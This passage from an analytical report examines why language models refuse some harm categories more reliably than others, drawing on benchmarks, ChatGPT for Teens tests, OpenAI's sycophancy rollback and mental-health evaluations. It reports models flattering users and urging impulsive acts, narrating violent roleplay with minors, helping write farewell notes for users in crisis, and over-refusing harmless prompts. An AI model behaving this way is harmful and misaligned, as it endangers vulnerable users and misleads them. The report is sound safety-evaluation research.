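| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 60% (specialised advice) | 63% (weapons) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 50% (weapons) | 50% (weapons) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 17% (defamation) | 17% (defamation) |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 40% (specialised advice) | 62% (child sexual exploitation) |

The spread in refusal rates across harm categories narrowed from 80 points in GPT-4o to 50 in GPT-5, or from 58 to 20 excluding the specialised advice category. It widened slightly between the two Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly as uneven as GPT-4o.

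Gemini 2.5 Pro declined only 46% of the requests about child sexual exploitation, a subject that models in 2024 refused more than almost any other. The rates exclude requests that a company's filters blocked before the model could answer, which may be why this one is so low. Google and xAI each blocked 19 of the 200 requests, and Anthropic blocked seven of those sent to Sonnet 4.6. If the filters caught the most blatant requests, the refusal rate for the rest would make the product seem less safe than it is. Anthropic's low rates on weapons may have the same cause.

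The test also does not independently confirm that models are still lax about advice, because about two-thirds of its prompts came from the 440 that Xie and colleagues had published two years earlier.

OpenAI's own test results are mixed. On its hard test conversations, the gap between results for hate and gore grew sharply from GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol. In cybersecurity, OpenAI reports that refusals of jailbreak requests rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which it credits to new training techniques. OpenAI also says that Astra is safer than Sol on challenging requests in general, while refusing fewer harmless ones. This overall gain could have occurred whether the differences between categories narrowed, widened or stayed the same.

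Assistants that people talk to also have uneven safety profiles. *Safety for Whom? Benchmarking Understanding Beyond Refusal in Egocentric Multimodal Assistants* (2026), a different paper from the *Safety for Whom?* on political persuasion, compared six types of harm in spoken requests to assistants that share the user's view and hearing. Compared with their own averages, most models gave unsafe answers less often for physical and financial harm and more often for privacy and psychological harm. Muse Spark 1.2 had a low overall rate of unsafe answers but was disproportionately weak on psychological harm.

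The evidence doesn't show that the gap between the best and worst categories has narrowed in general, though it probably has narrowed for OpenAI's models since GPT-4o, at least for plain requests. Newer models tend to be safer on average, but the average can improve without the weakest category catching up.

### ChatGPT for Teens

A single product can consistently refuse requests involving one harm but comply with requests involving a closely related one. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of prompts, filters and settings that it applies to accounts it believes belong to users aged 13 to 17. The product was assessed by the Youth AI Safety Institute, the research arm of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) draws on more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half sent before the launch and half after, and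 rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

Under OpenAI's written rules, the model should not take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay with a minor, even if it isn't graphic. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. It was much less consistent about violence. In one test, it declined to roleplay a person threatening to harm herself with a gun, then immediately narrated her raising the weapon. The same rule prohibits both kinds of roleplay, so this difference can't come from a policy that permits one of them.

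Even romantic roleplay was not refused consistently. ChatGPT turned down a user who wanted to kiss it, but when testers asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as a partner.

The largest part of the assessment was about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource, and chose 201. After the launch, ChatGPT offered a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource in 74% of these cases, down from 77%. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, with very different changes by topic:

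| Topic | Named a hotline before launch | Named a hotline after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

Some answers were adequate without a hotline. After the launch, 83% of the answers about eating disorders offered a resource other than a hotline, and ChatGPT encouraged users more often than before to talk to a trusted adult. It also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the psychiatrists thought none of them needed any.

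The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive dieting, so a test that only counted refusals would have missed most of the problems. A year earlier, Common Sense Media (2025) reported a similar pattern in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, which had improved at responding to explicit talk of suicide but often failed to recognise other mental health conditions.

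Homework was the clearest failure, if doing a user's assignment counts as one. When testers asked ChatGPT to complete an assignment with its tutoring mode switched off, it did so in all 80 attempts, though it usually suggested the mode first. Before the launch, it had done the assignment about 80% of the time.

OpenAI disputes much of this. A spokesperson told Fried (2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*) that the tests do not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice. OpenAI says its own larger-scale data show that users under 18 saw more hotline information over the period, not less. Both claims could be true, since the institute repeated a fixed set of prompts and OpenAI looked at what its users saw. OpenAI also says it consulted teenagers and education experts before deciding to let teenagers leave the tutoring mode, even during hours their parents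 have set aside for it.

The two sides also disagree about parental alerts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. According to Fried, OpenAI says much of this testing happened before the accounts finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute found that some accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI specified, and it stands by its interpretation.

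The launch may not have caused the changes found in the before-and-after comparison, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September. The testers also didn't measure how often they agreed with one another's scores. The Youth AI Safety Institute says it has full editorial independence, but some of its funding comes from companies whose products it assesses.

The results also reflect the whole product, including filters and instructions added for teenagers, so they can't show how much of the unevenness comes from safety training.

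### Small samples

Ten prompts per category are enough to find large differences between groups of models, but far too few to compare two categories in one model. A Wilson interval gives a range of underlying failure rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If a model fails on a share *p* of *n* prompts, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

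where *z* is 1.96. This gives the following ranges:

| Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 6% to 17% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |

When each category has only a few prompts, a model that fails once on fraud and three times on privacy may be equally safe on both. With 100 prompts per category, the same gap in failure rates would be clear evidence of a real difference.

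Looking for the worst of many categories makes the problem more serious. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 10% in each of the 44 categories that Xie and colleagues used, and that each prompt is an independent trial. With ten prompts per category, about 15 categories would show no failures. The chance that at least one category showed three or more failures would be 96%, and the chance that at least one showed four or more would be 43%. A report of the best and worst categories would therefore probably give a range from 0% to at least 30%, even though the true rates are identical.

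Averaging over 56 models removes much of this noise, so the low failure rate for harassment in 2024 isn't a fluke of one model's answers. But all 56 models received the same ten harassment prompts, so if two of those were unusually blatant, every model would look better on harassment than it was.

The test set-up can affect results as much as the sample. Prompts for chat models normally include special markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. When Xie and colleagues left these out, the failure rates of Llama 2 and Gemma models rose by 7 to 30 percentage points, while those of Llama 3 models hardly changed.

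### Judge models that err more on some harms

A judge model's errors can create an apparent gap between categories where none exists. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of fraud requests and 10% of medical advice requests. On fraud, the judge catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, so the measured failure rate is 11%. Medical advice is harder to judge. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers there but wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones, the measured rate is 27%. Testing more prompts wouldn't remove this gap, because a larger sample doesn't correct the judge's errors.

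Judges vary widely in how well they agree with human labels, which Xie and colleagues measured using Cohen's kappa. The small model they trained for the task scored 0.81 and GPT-4o scored 0.79, but WildGuard scored 0.61 and Llama Guard 2 only 0.39. Part of the gap may be because Llama Guard is designed to detect unsafe content, not to check whether the model did what the user asked.

*ALERT* used an earlier version of Llama Guard as its judge, and one result looks suspicious. All ten models were safe on at least 92% of the propaganda prompts, including Alpaca, which was safe on only 62% of prompts overall. Yet Zeng and colleagues found political persuasion among the least refused categories. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain the gap, but Llama Guard may also rarely label propaganda as unsafe. Tedeschi and colleagues checked Llama 2's near-perfect score with a second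 tool, Google's Perspective API, and found no harmful answers. This check is weak evidence, because in Xie and colleagues' comparison, the Perspective API's ratings matched human judgments hardly more than chance would.

Giving the judge separate instructions for each kind of harm seems to help. Zeng and colleagues did this and reached a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.69 in an earlier study that used the same instructions for every kind.

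Agreement can be poor in one category even when the overall kappa is high. Contreras reports a kappa of 0.85, based on 226 answers that one person checked. That is about 23 answers for each of the ten categories, too few to estimate any category's error rate. He also removed 24 prompts on which the judge was inconsistent. Five of these were about professional advice and none were about illegal activities or malicious use, which suggests that advice was harder to judge. One of the removed copyright prompts asked for the text of *War and Peace*, which is out of copyright in the original Russian.

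*IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, found that safety labels varied most on topics such as gender discrimination, caste stereotypes and political disinformation. Some of that variation probably comes from real differences between the models' answers, and some from the difficulty of deciding what counts as harmful.

### Refusals, safe answers and averages

Two profiles can also disagree because one counts refusals and the other counts safe answers, a difference that matters more for some harms than for others. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, measured the share of refusals among answers already labelled safe. For Qwen3.5-397B, the share was 77.7% for sexual and vulgar content and about 70% for both violence and illegal activities. Even in these categories, between a fifth and a third of the safe answers were not refusals. A test that treated every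 non-refusal as a failure would count those safe answers as failures.

The scoring method affects the 2024 results on advice most. Zeng and colleagues gave full marks only for a refusal, half marks for an ambiguous or evasive answer, and none for detailed help with a disclaimer. Their refusal rate counts only answers that received full marks. A model that answered a medical question carefully and told the user to see a doctor could therefore score the same as one that gave reckless advice.

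An average can hide the worst category, and it also depends on how many prompts each category has. Tedeschi and colleagues weight their overall score by the number of prompts, so the harms that crowdworkers chose to attack more often count for more. By that score, Zephyr, a model built on Mistral, was slightly safer than Mistral, at 77.9% compared with 75.5%. Zephyr was much safer on kidnapping (49.8% compared with 26.9%) but much less safe on hate speech against disabled people (71.7% compared with 91.7%).

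The same problem affects current leaderboards. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HELM Safety, a public ranking from Stanford that includes HarmBench. Models passed 67% of the HarmBench prompts, compared with 92% to 94% in the ranking's other sets of harmful requests, where there are few failures to compare. Of the 398 HarmBench prompts in the analysis, 100 are about copyright and only 25 are about harassment. A model that failed every harassment prompt and no others would score 94%, while one that did the same with copyright would score 75%.

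## Whether red-teaming attention causes the differences

Attackers concentrate on some harms, and models refuse some harms more reliably than others. If red-teaming attention causes these differences in refusal, models should be safest on the harms where attackers put in the most effort, after accounting for everything else that makes one harm easier to refuse than another.

### Attention and refusal compared

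Xie and colleagues counted prompts and measured refusals using the same 44 categories, so their results allow a direct comparison. In the ten public datasets they pooled, hacking, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes had far more than an even share of the prompts. Models most often refused requests in three other categories: harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. Some models, including several from Mistral, readily helped with fraud despite the large number of fraud prompts in those datasets.

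This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the number of public prompts about a harm predicts how well models refuse it. It is weaker evidence against the full version, partly because the result depends on how the taxonomy divides harms. Sexual content is one of the best-covered categories and sexual crimes are among the most refused, so a taxonomy that merged them would show a match between coverage and refusal.

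The answer also depends on which dataset is used to measure attention. In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers often chose hate speech and bullying for their attacks, and Anthropic trained on many of their conversations. Harassment received plenty of attention by this measure, and models refuse it well. But the same workers rarely tried child abuse, which models refuse about equally well.

A bigger problem is that public counts leave out private data. Yuan and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from real ChatGPT use, and more than half concerned illicit wrongdoing, including biology and cybersecurity. These were test prompts, so the training data may have a different mix, but they came from users, not from red-teamers or public datasets. A developer that trains on similar prompts could have thousands of examples of a harm that no published dataset covers.

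### Weaknesses that models share

If each developer's red team had its own blind spots, models from different developers should fail on different harms. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compared attack success rates across five categories: cybercrime, misinformation, fraud, harassment, and requests close to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For any two of the small models except Phi-3.5-mini, the success rates across these categories had a correlation between 0.69 and 0.97. Phi-3.5-mini and the larger Qwen2.5-72B did not fit the shared pattern.

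A correlation based on only five categories is very imprecise. It has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so some of these pairs fall short. If the pattern is real, it suggests a common cause, such as some harms being harder to refuse. Shared attention would also fit the pattern, because developers who train on the same public datasets would end up with the same gaps.

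In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models and concluded that they protect prominent racial and religious groups well but protect disabled people less. Because they saw this in models from several countries, they consider shared gaps in safety training data the simplest explanation, though they acknowledge that they can't verify it from the models' behaviour.

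Their evidence for a consistent pattern is thin. The clearest example is Airavata, an Indian model, which gave harmful answers to 9.0% of prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.2% of prompts across all groups. But DeepSeek-R1-7B did worst on prompts about Jewish people, giving harmful answers to 0.59% of them. Most of the rates are so small that the choice of judge model affects them more than the group does. One judge rated 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers harmful, and another rated 1.12% harmful.

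The audit is more useful on whether training or architecture shapes refusal. On a benchmark of borderline requests, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8%, although the models are similar in size and both rarely gave harmful answers. Models from the same family tended to behave alike across generations, which suggests that the developer's training choices matter, but the statistical tests for this were inconclusive because there were so few generations per family. The result also doesn't show whether the differences come from a developer's attention or its policy.

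### Deliberate policy

A model may comply with a request because its developer wants it to. Earlier versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 refused most requests for advice about adult content, while GPT-4o fulfilled most of them. Xie and colleagues connect the change to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behavior. The version published in May 2024 allowed discussion of adult topics but not erotica, and GPT-4o refused all ten requests for explicit sexual content. Someone who looked only at the failure rates might have concluded that OpenAI's red team had neglected adult topics.

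Policies on more serious harms have also changed. OpenAI used to have its models refuse anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues describe a newer rule that forbids the model from making a harmful act materially easier. The model may now give a broad overview of how thieves commonly steal cars, and a test that counts only refusals would score that answer as a failure.

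Policy can't explain answers that break the developer's own rules, such as the violent roleplay in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI also grades its hard test conversations against its own rules, and the failure rates still differ widely between categories. Comparing models' answers with their developers' policies, where they are public, would remove much of this confusion.

### Severity

Developers may train harder against the worst harms, whether or not attackers have found many failures there. Child-related crimes fit this explanation, since models refuse requests related to them well even though the law restricts direct testing for some of these crimes.

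In OpenAI's training, the safety part of the reward is 0 for a severe violation and between 0 and 1 for a minor or borderline one. Training can therefore penalize violations much more heavily in one category of harm than in another, even when both have the same number of training examples.

This kind of training can also reduce harm without reducing the failure rate. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that safe-completion training slightly increased unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illicit activity, but made the unsafe answers less severe overall. In a separate test on biology prompts, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from o3, an older OpenAI model, were rated moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking.

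Severity is only partly a competing explanation to attention, because it is one of the main reasons developers focus on a harm. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare harms that are about equally serious but receive unequal attention. Suicide and psychosis were close to such a pair at OpenAI until 2025.

### Ambiguous requests

Some harmful requests are hard to refuse because legitimate ones look much the same. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a technical question about the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a material used in fireworks. The model o3 answered it in full, but refused when the same question began by asking how to light the material at a distance. Most of the dual-use requests in OpenAI's sample, meaning those that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose, concerned illicit activity. Safety training could therefore look weaker for illicit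 activity than for hate speech even if red-teamers had given both equal attention.

The same researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe-completions. Both had the same architecture and amount of safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, with larger gains for illicit dual-use requests and malicious requests for hate speech than in most other categories. The gaps between categories therefore changed without a change in red-teaming effort, which is good evidence that attention isn't the only cause.

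Attention may still affect how well a model handles ambiguous requests. A red team that tries only blunt requests in a category, even thousands of them, won't collect the technical version of the fireworks question, so the developer will have no failure to train on.

### What the model knows

A model can't help with a harmful task it doesn't understand. When Xie and colleagues encoded their requests, for example by replacing each letter with another, most models produced nonsense, which counts as a refusal. GPT-4o could read two of the four codes, and its rate of failing to refuse rose by 12 and 16 percentage points on those two. A weak model may similarly look safe when asked about nerve agents because it knows too little chemistry.

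Models' lack of knowledge explains the differences for some harms better than for others. Harassment was among the most refused categories, even though writing an insulting message takes hardly any expertise. If a lack of knowledge explained the differences, harassment requests would be among those that models fulfil most easily.

### Filters

Filters probably explain some of the gaps in tests of commercial products, but not those in open-weight models that researchers run themselves. Al Hasan and Biswas ran their 21 models on their own computers, as did many of the teams that measured category profiles. Filters also can't explain why the same model refuses better after more training.

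### Probing where models already fail

Red-teamers may concentrate on a harm because models are bad at refusing requests related to it. If so, a simple comparison of harms that get more and less red-teaming could make red-teaming look useless or even harmful when it helps.

Suppose a model initially fulfils 60% of requests for help with consumer fraud and 10% of requests for help with harassment. The red team works only on fraud, and after training on its findings the model fulfils 20% of fraud requests and still 10% of harassment requests. Fraud has received the most attention and has the highest failure rate, even though that attention cut its failures by two-thirds.

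Researchers may have written so many prompts about fraud and hacking because models kept helping with them, which could explain the mismatch in Xie and colleagues' data. Results from a single point in time can't show whether the attention or the compliance came first, so it is more informative to compare the same categories before and after a developer starts focusing on them.

### The sycophancy update

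On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began reversing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harms by malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It was researching emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, but had not included it in its release checks.

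Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its other tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy to its release tests.

The case clearly supports one part of the hypothesis, that a harm nobody tests for can reach users. It doesn't show that a lack of attention made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The previous version hadn't been tested for sycophancy either, yet it behaved better, so the new rewards probably caused the problem that the missing test let through.

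Sycophancy also remained uneven after it became a well-known problem. In a 2026 post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic reported that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. A developer that tested sycophancy as one category could miss these differences.

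### OpenAI's work on mental health

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress, concentrating on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating models' answers and advising on the approach. OpenAI's standard tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide.

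OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of the model in 13 categories. Subtracting its scores from 100% gives the share of unsafe answers:

| Category | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Self-harm: intent | 12.6% | 6.7% |
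| Sexual exploitation | 21.5% | 9.0% |
| Non-violent crime | 28.0% | 20.0% |
| Threatening harassment | 34.7% | 29.4% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Average of the nine categories outside the update's focus | 19.6% | 14.6% |

The last row allows a difference-in-differences estimate, which helps separate the effect of the new work from general improvement. The nine categories outside the update's focus improved by an average of 5 percentage points. If the two newly tested categories would have improved by the same amount without the new work, that work reduced unsafe answers by about 60 points for delusions, psychosis and mania, and by about 42 points for emotional reliance.

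The improvement for self-harm was much smaller, at 6 to 9 points. OpenAI had worked on self-harm for longer, so less remained to fix, and a rate of unsafe answers that starts at 12.6% can't fall by 60 points. In relative terms, unsafe answers about self-harm fell by nearly half, compared with about a quarter in the nine other categories.

These results fit the hypothesis well. Psychosis is about as serious an emergency as suicide, but only suicide had a standard test. In August the model gave unsafe answers far more often about psychosis than about suicide, and most of the gap disappeared within two months of targeted work.

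But the size of the gap is hard to trust. OpenAI built all these tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it built the two new ones shortly before the update. If an exam contained only questions that one student recently got wrong, another student of equal ability would score better on it, because the two don't make exactly the same mistakes. The October model may have benefited in the same way, especially on the two new tests.

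Other measurements suggest that the improvement was real but perhaps smaller. OpenAI estimates that undesired answers in ordinary use fell by 65% for both psychosis and mania and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. These estimates are uncertain because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

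OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5, the August model, had already reduced poor answers in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. In the October work, besides finding failures, OpenAI made its written rules more explicit, drew up detailed guides to good and bad answers, and trained the model on the results. The before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of all the October work, of which red-teaming was only a part.

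OpenAI's choice of which conditions to work on first may have left gaps. In 2025 it started with psychosis and mania, reasoning that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. According to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, Common Sense Media found that year that chatbots badly handled conditions including depression, anxiety, eating disorders, psychosis and mania. In 2026, ChatGPT for Teens almost stopped naming hotlines in answers about depression. The hypothesis predicts this kind of gap, though it may be unrelated to OpenAI's choice.

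### Transluce's simulated users

OpenAI designed and graded most of its own tests, so an outside comparison over a longer period is useful. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published one in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The models came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek.

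Judge models scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are less clear-cut. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people use their chatbots, which made the simulated users more realistic.

The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also directed people to human support more often, but still had much room for improvement. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes separate research in which chatbots recognised distress well but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

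Many of the remaining problems arose when the user presented the situation as a practical task. Models still helped with creative writing about suicide, even when details suggested the story was about the user, and in a few cases they helped write farewell notes to loved ones. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that a single response now often combines safe and unsafe behaviour, such as advice to seek support followed by the requested note. A test that checked only for a hotline would pass that response.

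Transluce didn't measure what developers had tested, so its results can't show whether red-teaming attention caused the differences. The results fit the explanation that developers fixed explicit encouragement because they tested for it and missed farewell notes because they didn't. The pattern could also arise because requests for farewell notes are ambiguous, since a novelist may be writing about suicide and a dying patient may want help with a farewell letter. Transluce calls creative writing of this kind a grey area.

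The study is stronger evidence against filters as an explanation. Transluce had special access that let it compare the chatbot apps with the developer interfaces, which usually have fewer added safeguards. Apart from banners showing crisis resources, the apps weren't generally safer. For mental health, at least, the improvement seems to come mainly from the models. Transluce could test the oldest models only through the developer interface, so it can't say how they behaved in the apps.

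Public pressure makes the timing harder to interpret. OpenAI, Google and others face lawsuits over users who killed themselves after discussing suicide with a chatbot. Such pressure could have led developers to change their policies, filters and training at the same time as their testing.

### The same harms in other languages

Comparing the same harm across languages holds constant several things that differ between harms, while red-teaming attention still varies enormously. A request for fake reviews, for example, is no less harmful in Tamil than in English, and a developer's policy on it is presumably the same. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 papers and describes benchmarks, red-teaming and filters as predominantly English. It cites an earlier survey in which 78.5% of safety datasets were exclusively in English.

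The datasets in their review covered 111 languages, but very unevenly. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets and French in 19, while Burmese and Tagalog appeared in only one. Toxicity was the most common topic, and only 30% of the datasets explicitly included adversarial examples. Speakers of a neglected language may therefore be served by few testers, who check for only a narrow range of harms.

Xie and colleagues translated the same 440 requests into five languages. Adding the changes they report to the English failure rates gives these results for four of the models:

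| Model | English | French | Chinese | Tamil | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 32% | 32% | 31% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 27% | 28% | 55% | 49% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | 26% | 31% | 74% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 74% | 70% | 18% | 39% |

Gemma was four times as likely to fulfil a harmful request in Tamil or Marathi as in English. Most likely, it had learned enough Tamil in pretraining to help, but its safety training had covered too little Tamil for it to refuse. Policy and severity explain the gap poorly, because the requests were the same.

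Mistral looks much safer in Tamil than in English, but Xie and colleagues attribute this to its poor Tamil. This is another case where a model's ability can obscure what it has learned to refuse. GPT-4o was about equally safe in all these languages. Either OpenAI had covered them in its safety training, or refusals learned in English carried over. If they did carry over, uneven attention needn't lead to uneven safety in a capable model.

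These models date from 2024, but Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed papers from 2021 to mid-2025 and found that safeguards often weakened outside English. Languages are also an imperfect parallel for kinds of harm, because a model may treat a translated request as the same request, while fraud and self-harm have less in common.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a more recent multilingual study, suggests that attention isn't the only reason models are weaker against some harms. It tested seven open models with attacks derived from labelled prompts. Attacks involving crimes and illegal activities succeeded most often in every model, followed by other harm and misuse, then explicit content. The success rate for crime ranged from 0.3% for a Qwen model to 25.9% for the larger of two Apertus models, but in all seven it was roughly two to three times the rate for harm and misuse.

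The developers had evidently made very different amounts of progress on safety, yet these broad categories ranked in the same order for all of them. That is easier to explain if requests about crime are generally harder to refuse, or if the developers all used similar data, than if each red team happened to neglect crime. The order of narrower categories varied more. Misuse of code was the weakest category for one model and in the middle for another, so each developer's own choices could explain more of the variation there.

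### A randomised experiment

In all these comparisons, developers chose where to direct their red-teaming, and their reasons may also have affected the results. An experiment could remove this problem by assigning red-teaming effort to categories at random, so that it no longer depended on severity, policy or earlier failures.

Researchers could start with a small open model and 40 harm categories. For each of 20 training runs, they would pick a new random set of categories, give red-teamers a fixed number of hours on each, and train a fresh copy of the model on the failures the red-teamers found. Each category would receive attention in some runs and none in others, so researchers could compare how the model handles fraud with and without that attention, instead of comparing fraud with harassment.

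Transfer makes the analysis harder, because a category may improve even in runs where it received no attention. A simple model for the results is

ln *f*ᵢᵣ = *a*ᵢ − *b* *n*ᵢᵣ − *c* *m*ᵢᵣ + error

Here *f*ᵢᵣ is the failure rate for category *i* after run *r*, *n*ᵢᵣ is the effort spent on that category, and *m*ᵢᵣ is the effort spent on all the others. The term *a*ᵢ covers whatever makes the category easy or hard in every run, such as its ambiguity. The effect of direct attention is *b*, and the average effect of attention to other harms is *c*.

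The total effort must vary between runs. If it were always *N*, then *m*ᵢᵣ would equal *N* − *n*ᵢᵣ, and the equation would become

ln *f*ᵢᵣ = (*a*ᵢ − *cN*) − (*b* − *c*) *n*ᵢᵣ + error

The experiment could then measure only the difference between *b* and *c*. A small difference might mean that red-teaming helps every category equally or that it helps none of them. Giving attention to 10 categories in some runs and 30 in others would distinguish these two cases. If *b* is large and *c* is close to zero, uneven attention produces uneven safety. If *b* and *c* are both large and about equal, it hardly matters which harms the red team chooses.

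The final test should cover all 40 categories with fresh prompts, written by people who haven't seen the attacks. It also needs harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, so that blanket caution isn't mistaken for a large *c*. The people or judge models scoring the answers shouldn't know which categories received attention.

With 200 prompts per category, a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 10% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points in a single pair of runs. Training results also vary by chance, as they did in the political persuasion experiments. Repeating the runs would reduce both kinds of noise.

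One more comparison would separate the effect of red-teaming from the effect of the amount of training data. In some runs, randomly chosen categories would receive the same number of training examples, but the examples would come from standard templates instead of attackers. If the template examples worked equally well, developers could protect a neglected harm without red-teaming it first.

A result from a small model might not hold for a much larger one, as GPT-4o's consistency across languages suggests. Developers could check by randomly assigning a small part of their own red-teaming hours to different kinds of harm and recording the assignments. They would need to exclude the most dangerous harms, since deliberately neglecting those in a released model could hurt people.

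## How to divide a testing budget among harms

Assigning red-teaming effort at random would help show the effect of red-teaming attention, but a developer preparing a release needs to divide its limited tests deliberately. Statisticians have worked since at least the 1930s on the similar problem of dividing a limited number of survey interviews among groups of people. The best division depends on what the developer wants to learn from the tests.

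### Four ways to divide 1,000 tests

Suppose a developer can run 1,000 tests across three harm categories. In this invented example, consumer fraud makes up 70% of users' harmful requests, harassment 20% and self-harm 10%. The model fulfils 2% of the fraud requests, 10% of the harassment requests and 40% of the self-harm requests. Its overall failure rate, weighted by each category's share of requests, is 0.7 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.4%.

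The developer could divide its 1,000 tests equally among the three categories. It could also divide them by use, with 700 for fraud, 200 for harassment and 100 for self-harm, or by severity. If it judges that, compared with a fraud failure, a harassment failure is twice as bad and a self-harm failure is seven times as bad, fraud gets 100 tests, harassment 200 and self-harm 700.

The fourth rule is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which gives the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate. If *w*_c is a category's share of use, *p*_c its failure rate and *n*_c its number of tests, the variance of the estimate is the sum over all categories of

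*w*_c² *p*_c(1 − *p*_c) / *n*_c

For a fixed total number of tests, this sum is smallest when

*n*_c is proportional to *w*_c √(*p*_c(1 − *p*_c))

The square root measures how unpredictable the result of a single test is. It is zero if the model always refuses or always complies, and largest if it fails half the time. Here it is 0.14 for fraud, 0.30 for harassment and 0.49 for self-harm. Multiplying by the shares of use gives 0.098, 0.060 and 0.049, which add up to 0.207. Fraud therefore gets 0.098/0.207 of the tests, or about 473. Harassment gets about 290 and self-harm about 237.

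| Rule | Fraud | Harassment | Self-harm | 95% margin of error on the overall rate | Expected failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 333 | 333 | 334 | ±1.34 points | 173 |
| Shares by use | 700 | 200 | 100 | ±1.46 points | 74 |
| Shares by severity | 100 | 200 | 700 | ±2.12 points | 302 |
| Neyman | 473 | 290 | 237 | ±1.28 points | 133 |

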